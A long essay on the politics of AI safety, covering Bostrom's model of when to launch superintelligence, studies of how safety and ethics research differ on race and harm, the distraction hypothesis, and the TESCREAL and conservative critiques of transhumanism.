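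Even if the advocates do reduce the risk for everyone, some people will give up more than others to achieve it. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. When a ship is about to sink in a storm, everyone with goods aboard wants to save it, but the captain still has to choose whose goods to throw overboard. Under a rule called general average, all the owners share the loss, so it doesn't fall only on the merchant whose goods were thrown away.

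AI policy has no such rule. A pause would most hurt people waiting for something that faster progress might bring, such as a treatment. It could also preserve the lead of companies and countries that already have strong models. Limits on chip exports hurt buyers abroad, while laboratories in the exporting country keep their supply. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists these limits among the policies that would probably slow AI even if governments adopted them for other reasons.

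He also compares ways of pausing. A company with a lead over its rivals could use that lead to take extra precautions, and the pause would end automatically when they caught up. A government moratorium might exempt national security, which would push the work into the military and away from public view. A worldwide ban would need strict enforcement, and Bostrom fears that the enforcers could become tyrannical or never lift the ban. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, but they show that two people who both want to avoid extinction can have good reasons to oppose each other's plans. A dissident in a police state, for example, has more to fear from a global system of inspection than a citizen of Denmark does.

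Cremer and Kemp give the example of the United States, where the threat of nuclear war led to much greater official secrecy and left one person, the president, able to order a nuclear attack. Americans all wanted to survive, but they did not necessarily all want this arrangement, and Cremer and Kemp doubt it made the country safer.

### The old and the dying

The hardest case for the common-interest argument is someone who will soon die anyway. Bostrom's paper sets out that person's position using a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence is not safe either. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

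In his simplest model, the choice is to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching lengthens the average life when

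(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent, the point where the gamble breaks even in years of life. Bostrom does not recommend taking that risk. The break-even point also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, it would fall to 33 percent.

Age hardly matters in this version. Someone with two years left breaks even at 99.9 percent, and someone with 60 years left at 96 percent. Their interests diverge once waiting can make the launch safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. He calculates the best delay for the average person. The table applies his formula to other life expectancies, assuming the risk falls by a tenth each year.

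| Expected years left | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 60 | 13% | 13 years |

A patient with two years left would launch immediately at a risk of 80 percent, while a student with 60 years left would want to wait until the risk had fallen to 13 percent. They want opposite policies even though both are trying to live as long as possible.

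Bostrom adds that the best delay is longer if people care less about distant years, or if they value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. It is shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to study, so he favours quick progress to that point and then a short pause, often of months or a few years.

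Besides the old and the sick, Bostrom includes the poor and the miserable among those who should prefer an early launch, because they have less to lose. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he finds that their youth does not fully make up for their shorter lives. If he is right, a delay would do the most harm to several of the groups that critics accuse AI safety advocates of ignoring.

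There are good reasons to doubt that he is right about the dying. In his model, the risk of death drops on the day of the launch, but real treatments take time to develop, test and distribute. If a cure took three years to arrive, a patient with two expected years left would have only about a 22 percent chance of living to receive it, but would still face the whole risk of the launch on the first day. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines.

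In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic called the paper a technically correct calculation with almost no relevance to policy, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Commenters pointed out that ordinary people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and is worth studying separately for that reason. The paper says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

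The writer Olle Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His example shows that self-interest, as Bostrom calculates it, does not always predict what a person will support. But he is neither very old nor dying, and one man's opinion proves little about his generation.

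Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up in exchange for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who would have made decisions on their behalf consistently underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep their time. Bostrom uses this to argue that life after 80 is still worth a great deal to those who have it. The study also shows how easily well-meaning representatives, even those close to a patient, misjudge what the patient would choose. That is a reason to ask old people about AI before saying which side they support.

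The comparison with surgery has another weakness. A patient can consent to an operation that puts only himself at risk, but launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, so if the dying man takes the gamble, the student takes it too. Bostrom's numbers help show what each of them stands to gain or lose, but somebody still has to decide between their interests.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

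The length of the best delay also depends on whose interests one counts. In 2003 Bostrom took the impersonal view and found that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity's survival more likely. In 2026 he counted only people now alive and found that the best delay was usually a few years or less.

Cremer and Kemp had made a similar point about the whole field of existential risk. They wrote as insiders, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They criticized what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they found in Bostrom's early papers and, in varying degrees, in the field's best-known books. It combines longtermism with the beliefs that the best outcome has the most total well-being and that humans may become far better off by turning themselves into something beyond human.

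These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Bostrom's early definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. People who lived sustainably and as equals for a billion years, with little new technology, would have suffered one, just as if nuclear war had wiped them out. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. Their evidence is thin, mainly a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured judging acts by their consequences and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association whose respondents were 90 percent male. They acknowledge that public opinion needs much more research, and that an unpopular moral view may still be correct.

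Ord tried to avoid imposing a view of the good future by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect together, for as long as necessary, on what it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell when humanity's prospects are safe without first deciding which prospects matter. They also ask who "we" is when Ord writes that "we" could steer humanity to safety.

They do accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, and expect far more disagreement about anything beyond that. So they propose studying what could kill everyone separately from which futures are good, and having deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens judge the field's policy proposals. They argue that people who bear a risk should help to choose it, that varied groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters would block extreme measures. They note that citizens are often more cautious than their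 governments. If that holds for AI, a public vote might suit safety advocates better than it would suit Bostrom's hypothetical patient.

The paper's reception became part of the dispute. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post published with the paper, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication because they feared offending donors. Leading effective altruists replied in the comments. MacAskill said he was sorry and offered to fund serious criticism, and Open Philanthropy staff said that publishing such work would not count against anyone. These were generous replies to the complaint about intimidation, but donors still decide what to fund, even when they welcome criticism.

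Another commenter called the paper poorly argued and too broad. He said it ignored the usual case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, and never explained how a democracy would take account of future generations. The objection about future generations is serious, because living voters might risk unborn people's chance to exist. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to a different critic, argues that one can care greatly about the far future without wanting a technological utopia. That argument applies here too, but it works better as a defence of longtermism than of the early definition of existential catastrophe, which put technology at its centre.

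These replies are all compatible with what Cremer and Kemp concede about extinction, and the common-interest argument is sound that far. Almost everyone has reason to want any future superintelligence not to kill them. Even the patient with two years left would prefer a safe launch to a dangerous one on the same day. Advocates who make models safer without delaying them or restricting who can use them can fairly claim to serve nearly everyone. But people have no common interest in a pause, an export ban or a central authority, because each burdens some people more than others. A student and her dying grandfather can both want humanity to survive and still vote differently on a ten-year moratorium.

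## Whose harms count as safety problems

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can help someone build a weapon, but not whether it marks down black job applicants. The company can truthfully announce that the model passed every safety test, and it may have left black applicants out without meaning to. If "safety" means protection against weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, discrimination doesn't count as a safety problem and loses the attention and money that go with the word. A field can exclude people through its definition of safety even if its members come from every group.

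By 2023, work labelled "AI safety" was attracting a good deal of money. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large general-purpose models and was planning a summit on AI safety. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science and technology office, thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that governments and companies were already using it to set priorities.

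*AI safety on whose terms?* concludes that only a "sociotechnical" approach can limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying technical risks as part of the social systems around them. An engineer can measure how accurately a hospital's model predicts illness, but a sociotechnical researcher would also ask whose records went into the model, who acts on its predictions and whether a patient can challenge one. The approach also suits catastrophic risks, because a warning sign in a laboratory won't prevent harm if the company is afraid to delay a launch.

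Safety research grew while trust and safety teams shrank. This suggests that the research may have taken money from those teams but doesn't prove that it did, because technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time.

### Attempts to widen the word

Some officials had already used "safety" more broadly. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias among the harms that its principle of safe and effective systems should address. In November 2023, during the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to the most vulnerable. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) pointed out that even this speech tied policy firmly to "safe AI". Critics can therefore try to broaden what safety covers or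 reject it as the goal.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether the harm is bias, misinformation or a system that escapes control. This would stop funders from rejecting a project merely because of how it is categorized. But people who disagree about the chance of extinction will still rank the same projects differently. A broader definition of "safety" could also help a company advertise a good result on bias as "safety" while ignoring loss of control.

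AI safety research may already be broader than its reputation suggests. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and added others by following references from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 candidates, they kept 383 whose stated motives included a clear need for safe AI. The search ended on 1 November 2023.

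The review sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails on messy or unusual data. Others included attacks that deceive a model and unsafe experiments by a system that learns through trial and error. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

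These findings show that safety researchers do not work only on a distant future. They are a weaker answer to people who complain about discrimination, which is not one of the eight kinds of risk. A researcher who makes a classifier less sensitive to mislabelled photographs is working on a present system, but may never check whether it makes more mistakes with dark-skinned faces. The search was also broad, since the term "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most unreviewed work and forums such as LessWrong, where talk of extinction is much more common.

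### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart safety and ethics research are, using a network that links people who have written a paper together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject.

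Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join authors from the same field, which was 83.1 percent. By a rough calculation from their numbers, it would be about 50 percent if the authors who worked in only one field had chosen one another at random. People in the two fields therefore write mostly with others in their own field.

Some of the other results suggest a smaller gap. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were "mixed", meaning their papers matched keywords from both lists. That figure probably overstates the overlap, since the safety list includes general words like "testing", which any ethics researcher might use.

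Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

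They then counted how many pairs of authors they could connect in five steps from co-author to co-author. They connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with the 21.5 percent expected by chance. But they connected only 15 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so on this measure ethics researchers are, if anything, harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers.

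Scientists generally write with colleagues in their own speciality, and Roytburg and Miller did not compare the division between safety and ethics with divisions between other neighbouring fields. Their network shows a division in who collaborates, but it can't show whether people read work from the other field. Finding out whose harms each field examines would take a different kind of study.

### Race in 69,290 papers

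Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, attempted such a study. Mírian Silva did most of her work on it during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro works at the research institute Data & Society. They start from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he were humanity itself. They suspected that AI safety researchers call a harm a catastrophe when it would affect him and "bias" when it affects black people. They also draw on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the movement's ideas can be traced to eugenics, but Silva and Oduro's count of papers doesn't depend on it.

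The study covers every main-track paper with a usable abstract from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, 69,290 in all. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover ethics and society. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning.

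This first pass kept 8,374 papers on ethics or safety. A later version of the model, given longer instructions, rechecked them and removed those that raised ethics or safety only as a side note, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For each, the model recorded the methods, the type of evidence, any mention of harm to people, and how the abstract treated race.

Silva and Oduro checked the labels by having a model from another family label samples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for whether a paper belonged to either field and 0.91 for whether it named black communities. It was 0.70 for harm to people, but only 0.46 for whether ethics or safety was central enough for the paper to stay in the study.

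One of the two authors then judged all 131 disagreements between the models from the titles and abstracts, and sided with the original label in 96. This is a useful check on the disputed papers, but it wasn't independent and can't catch mistakes that both models made. Silva and Oduro promise to release their data once a venue accepts the paper, which will let others repeat the work.

The researchers found that safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). That year safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. They had stated three expectations in advance, along with the results that would contradict them.

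| Expectation | What would contradict it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety grows | It rises there alongside safety | 55% of race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all papers |
| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | They study people, systems in use or audits about as often as ethics researchers do | 1.1% of safety papers studied people, against 10.5% of ethics papers |
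| Researchers describe racial harm as bias | They describe it in safety terms | 3 of 254 race-focused papers used safety terms |

Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only as a feature of a dataset. Of the other two, one presented a way to look inside image-generating models and applied it to bias, and the other used Indigenous ideas to discuss the control of advanced AI. None named black or African-diaspora communities.

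Ethics researchers also rarely name black communities, doing so in 77 papers, or 1.8 percent. At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named them, so chance can hardly explain their absence from the safety papers.

### How far the definition produces the result

Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They took this definition from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, because companies use these to decide when they must act. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless its main concern is the safety of the most advanced models. They admit that research on race falls under ethics partly because of how they defined the categories.

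Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the 4,317 papers in both studies. The two teams agreed on 81 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but on only 27 percent of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning, and about 10 percent under ethics.

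They invite readers who prefer a wider definition of safety to add the reliability papers to the safety total. But they looked for race only in papers they had classed as safety or ethics, so their study doesn't measure how often reliability papers mention it. That is the most important missing number, because the field under a wider definition might pay more attention to race, or just as little.

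They also found that 11.3 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics papers. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because they defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, which almost guaranteed a high figure for ethics papers. And they did not count catastrophic risk or "harmful content" alone, so a paper about preventing AI from causing human extinction could be counted as mentioning no harm to people.

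They used three measures to guard against such problems. One is how often safety papers mention race, which depends on which papers count as safety, although they say that none of the measures depends on their classes. Another, the vocabulary that an abstract uses for racial harm, may also depend on the classes, because the model saw each paper's class before it judged the vocabulary. "Bias" and "fairness" are typical ethics words as well as the usual words for such harm.

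Only the measure of where researchers publish on race is largely free of this difficulty. The concentration of this work at three small ethics conferences is therefore the most reliable of these results, although people who study race may prefer conferences where reviewers know the subject.

Abstracts can also omit relevant work. A researcher might test a safeguard on several dialects but report the results only in the body of the paper. Because a 200-word abstract covers what she thought worth highlighting, it is good evidence of a field's priorities but weaker evidence of everything the field does. Silva and Oduro plan to check some of the full texts.

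Silva and Oduro's figures also contradict the idea that safety researchers neglect racism because they are busy with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, attacks that expose their weaknesses, or training them to behave. Many of these researchers may have catastrophe in mind, and Silva and Oduro did not count the workshops, preprints and company reports where others publish. Still, neither catastrophe nor race gets much direct attention in the main conference papers.

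### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 editorial in which Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords wrote that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Both statements assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Researchers can test this assumption, which is called the distraction hypothesis.

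Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for sex and ideology and registered their hypotheses beforehand.

Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

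The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. The adjusted *P* is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
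| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In February, the headlines also raised concern about present harms, so alarm about one danger from AI may spread to others. In the June experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

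The May result on impact is the exception. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not appear in the larger June experiment, which is a good reason to doubt it. Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their article's title claims a little more than that.

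Even a clear result would apply only to what individuals think shortly after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. Participants can also rate both dangers a nine, whereas a foundation with $10 million cannot give all of it to both causes, and a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings. Legislators could therefore spend a whole session on superintelligence even if voters still cared about biased hiring software.

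*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the risks of treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms harder to see.

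Silva and Oduro claim that safety gained its position partly through money and political influence, but they do not measure either. They cite recent California and New York laws on the most advanced models as examples of the political shift. Those laws would be evidence that safety distracts from present harms only if legislators would otherwise have done more about those harms. A good test would track grants, regulators' staffing and the contents of bills over several years, and compare places where extinction dominated the debate with places where it did not.

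Their data allow a rough test of whether the growth of safety research reduced ethics' share of papers. While safety grew, ethics rose from 4.6 to 6 percent of all papers. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69, or from 0.24 to 0.34 percent of all papers. So safety did not shrink ethics' share at these conferences, although ethics might have grown faster without it.

### When a field may specialise

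Safety researchers can reply that every field specialises. Nobody expects a malaria researcher to study cancer too, or takes their focus as a denial that cancer kills. Bristow and colleagues recommend that institutions make different teams responsible for different concerns. Specialists can still help each other. Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics researchers could audit models for bias using safety researchers' methods for looking inside them.

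A safety team can reasonably reply that it specialises in something other than present harms, as long as someone else works on those harms and has enough money to do so. A company that dissolves the team responsible for present harms can't use that defence.

Some advocates also rank the harms they specialise in above others. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said that machines more intelligent than people are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Either man may be right, but advocates who rank harms need to defend the probabilities behind their ranking, and they can't do that by appealing to the division of labour.

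Specialisation does not excuse researchers from addressing harms caused by their own work. Silva and Oduro list papers which found that filters for toxic language and training meant to align models harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who reported this presented it as an ethics problem. But a filter that fails some users has failed as a safety measure, and the people who build it are in the best position to test whom it silences.

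Most company safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control that trigger extra safeguards, but none for discrimination. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

There is a reasonable argument for the usual practice of setting thresholds for dangerous abilities but not for bias. A threshold suits an ability that a model either has or lacks, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Every model is biased to some degree, and how much is too much depends on whether someone uses it to write poems or to choose tenants. Discrimination law may also apply to landlords and employers regardless of the software they use. But a company that relies on this argument should still test for bias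 before a launch and give someone the power to act on the results, whether or not it calls this safety work.

A public body has less freedom to define safety narrowly, because it acts for people who never agreed to the specialists' definition. Some of them live in poorer countries, and Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* calls for definitions of safety that are less centred on the West. If a government sets up an institute for "AI safety" and nothing comparable for discrimination, the specialists' choice of subject becomes public policy.

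In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a workshop that brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to an account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, much safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know a great deal about the harms involved. The account leaves open what part these groups should play in developing AI.

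## Who has a place in the futures that advocates describe

A group can survive every catastrophe that safety researchers list and still have no place in the future that follows. Many deaf people see deafness as the basis of a language and a community, and don't want a cure. If genetic technology let every couple choose to have a hearing child, and nearly all of them did, sign-language communities would disappear within a few generations without anyone having hurt a deaf person.

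A bus driver could lose out differently. He might live as he does now, except that machines would do his job and he would depend on whatever their owners chose to give him. A prosperous village might keep its customs and income but live under rules that a few people in San Francisco wrote without consulting the villagers.

A plan for the future can leave people out because they don't survive as a distinct group, get no share of the gains, or have no say in the choice. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a generous pension would give a bus driver a share of the gains but no vote on how the machines are used.

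### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, make the best-known case that the futures imagined in Silicon Valley have no room for ordinary humanity. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to escape biological limits such as ageing.
- Extropianism: the first organised form of transhumanism, from the late 1980s, devoted to perpetual progress.
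- Singularitarianism: machines more intelligent than people will soon transform the world faster than anyone can follow.
- Cosmism: humans will merge with their technology and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism: the community around the LessWrong forum, which tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism and longtermism, which supply the last three letters.

Torres describes what the TESCREAL ideologies have in common in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The first four in the acronym are versions of transhumanism, and the rest developed among many of the same people. Their followers hope that humans will re-engineer themselves, stop dying and fill space with trillions of "posthumans", and that a superintelligence will make this happen soonest. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether AI will kill everyone first but want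 much the same future.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises a paper in which Gebru and Torres trace the link to eugenics through transhumanism. First-wave eugenicists, following the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Its supporters reject the first wave's prejudices, but Gebru and Torres doubt that they have escaped them. DAIR, Gebru's institute, adds on its page for the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build general AI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

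Part of the evidence concerns the origins of transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. That is weak evidence about people who want longer lives today. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth control clinic, was also a eugenicist, and few people now hold this against contraception.

Evidence of advocates' attitudes counts for more. Torres cites an old email in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has repudiated the email and apologised for it, though Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. Torres also cites a report that leaders of effective altruism tested a scoring system for members that deducted points for an IQ below 120. People who rank one another by intelligence may well plan a future that favours intelligent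 people.

Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom lists among existential risks the possibility that less intellectual people will outbreed the rest. This evidence is weaker, because Bostrom went on to say in the original 2002 paper that evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments make the question irrelevant.

The thesis is also unclear about whom it covers. Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideas, and later in the same article as anyone linked to more than one. The looser definition includes a longtermist effective altruist who works on pandemics and finds the idea of uploading minds to computers repellent.

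### Brennan's rebuttal

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label explains something. Just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech, an outsider would notice that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the whole future. But Brennan complains that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who joins it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

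Torres suspects that longtermists are willing to sacrifice living people for a distant paradise. Brennan replies that longtermists mostly do ordinary things, such as raising money and talking to governments, and that large funders in the movement divide their spending between present and future people. Brennan sees the disagreement over priorities as factual, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, with or without longtermism.

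Brennan then asks who has a place in the future that Torres wants. Torres has called for slowing or stopping technological innovation, and elsewhere for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature. Brennan allows that Torres may not mean this literally. Torres accuses others of ableism, but if these calls were followed literally, many disabled people who need machines to breathe would die, as would premature babies in intensive care.

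However, Brennan says almost nothing about eugenics or the attitudes that Gebru and Torres document, which leaves a large gap in the rebuttal. Brennan also concedes much of what matters here, writing that the dispute is entirely about what utopia should look like and that people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16" should have more voice in it.

### Creatures, not gods

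Conservatives also object to transhumanism, and they gave it much attention at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. Senator Josh Hawley made the most complete argument in his speech, extracts of which his office published as *ICYMI* (2025). He said that America rests on the worth of the common man, and that "the transhumanist ideal rejects the common man's worth". He argued that people are "creatures—not gods", that their weaknesses teach them humility and compassion, and that no class of men may rule over the others because there is only one God.

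Rachel Bovard opened the National Conservatism Conference by saying that conservatism is about human dignity, according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) listed the attack on the tech right first among the event's themes. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, called for a holy war against AI developers. He later confronted Palantir's Shyam Sankar from the floor and told him that the AI industry shared "virtually no ideological overlap" with national conservatism, according to a press account reposted in the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025).

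Hawley's argument is both religious and political, and the political part doesn't depend on the religious part. In 2004, Francis Fukuyama called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas without basing his case on God. He argued that equal rights depend on a belief that all people share a common human nature. If some families buy their children better memories and longer lives, their descendants may stop regarding everyone else as equals.

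Bostrom answered this sort of objection in 2005, arguing that human and posthuman dignity are compatible and that societies can extend rights to both. People already differ enormously in ability and still have equal votes. His answer is good on legal rights but weaker on competition, because a student may not feel free to refuse a memory implant once everyone else applying for the same job has one.

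The religious half of the argument can't persuade people who don't believe in a creator, but many people do, and distaste for enhancement extends well beyond them. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want a chip that would make healthy people think better. Religious respondents were the most doubtful about such technologies. Exceptions include members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, who think they have a religious duty to become more like God.

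AI safety advocates disagree about transhumanism. Bostrom has defended it for decades. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but he also wants researchers to make people more intelligent, so that wiser humans can solve the problem later. Hawley thinks this would replace one attempt to play God with another. Torres counted the Future of Life Institute as a moderate part of the TESCREAL world in 2023, but the institute's 2026 Pro-Human declaration rejects a posthuman future. Critics who say that all advocates want a posthuman future are therefore wrong about some of the most active campaigners, though right about several of the writers who first persuaded people that AI was dangerous.

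### A share of the gains

People in San Francisco have a name for the bus driver's position, the "permanent underclass". Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, explains the theory behind the phrase. According to the theory, people have a short time left to build wealth. Once machines can do all human work, the rich will use machines instead of hiring people, nobody else will be able to earn their way up, and everyone will stay in the class they are in at that point.

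Most economists and AI experts don't expect a permanent underclass, Sun reports. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, a conversation with Truex, she called the phrase partly a joke, but said the vast majority of people she knew in the industry expected AI to increase inequality unless somebody prevented it. She gave their experience with programming as a reason to discount their forecasts. They have watched AI transform that work, but most jobs don't have as much training data, aren't done entirely on a computer, and don't produce results that are as easy to check as whether code runs. Kantrowitz (2026), in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?*, also thinks the outcome is unlikely and calls the predictions too pessimistic about human nature.

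Many readers who replied to Sun on Instagram told her that America already had an underclass. To them, the only new thing was that well-paid programmers might join it.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes fun of the anxiety about being shut out of the wealth AI creates. He argues that AI either kills everyone or creates such abundance that wealth hardly matters, with only a "tiny shoreline" of futures in between where oligarchs capture the gains. Even in those futures, he thinks people would be fine. Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

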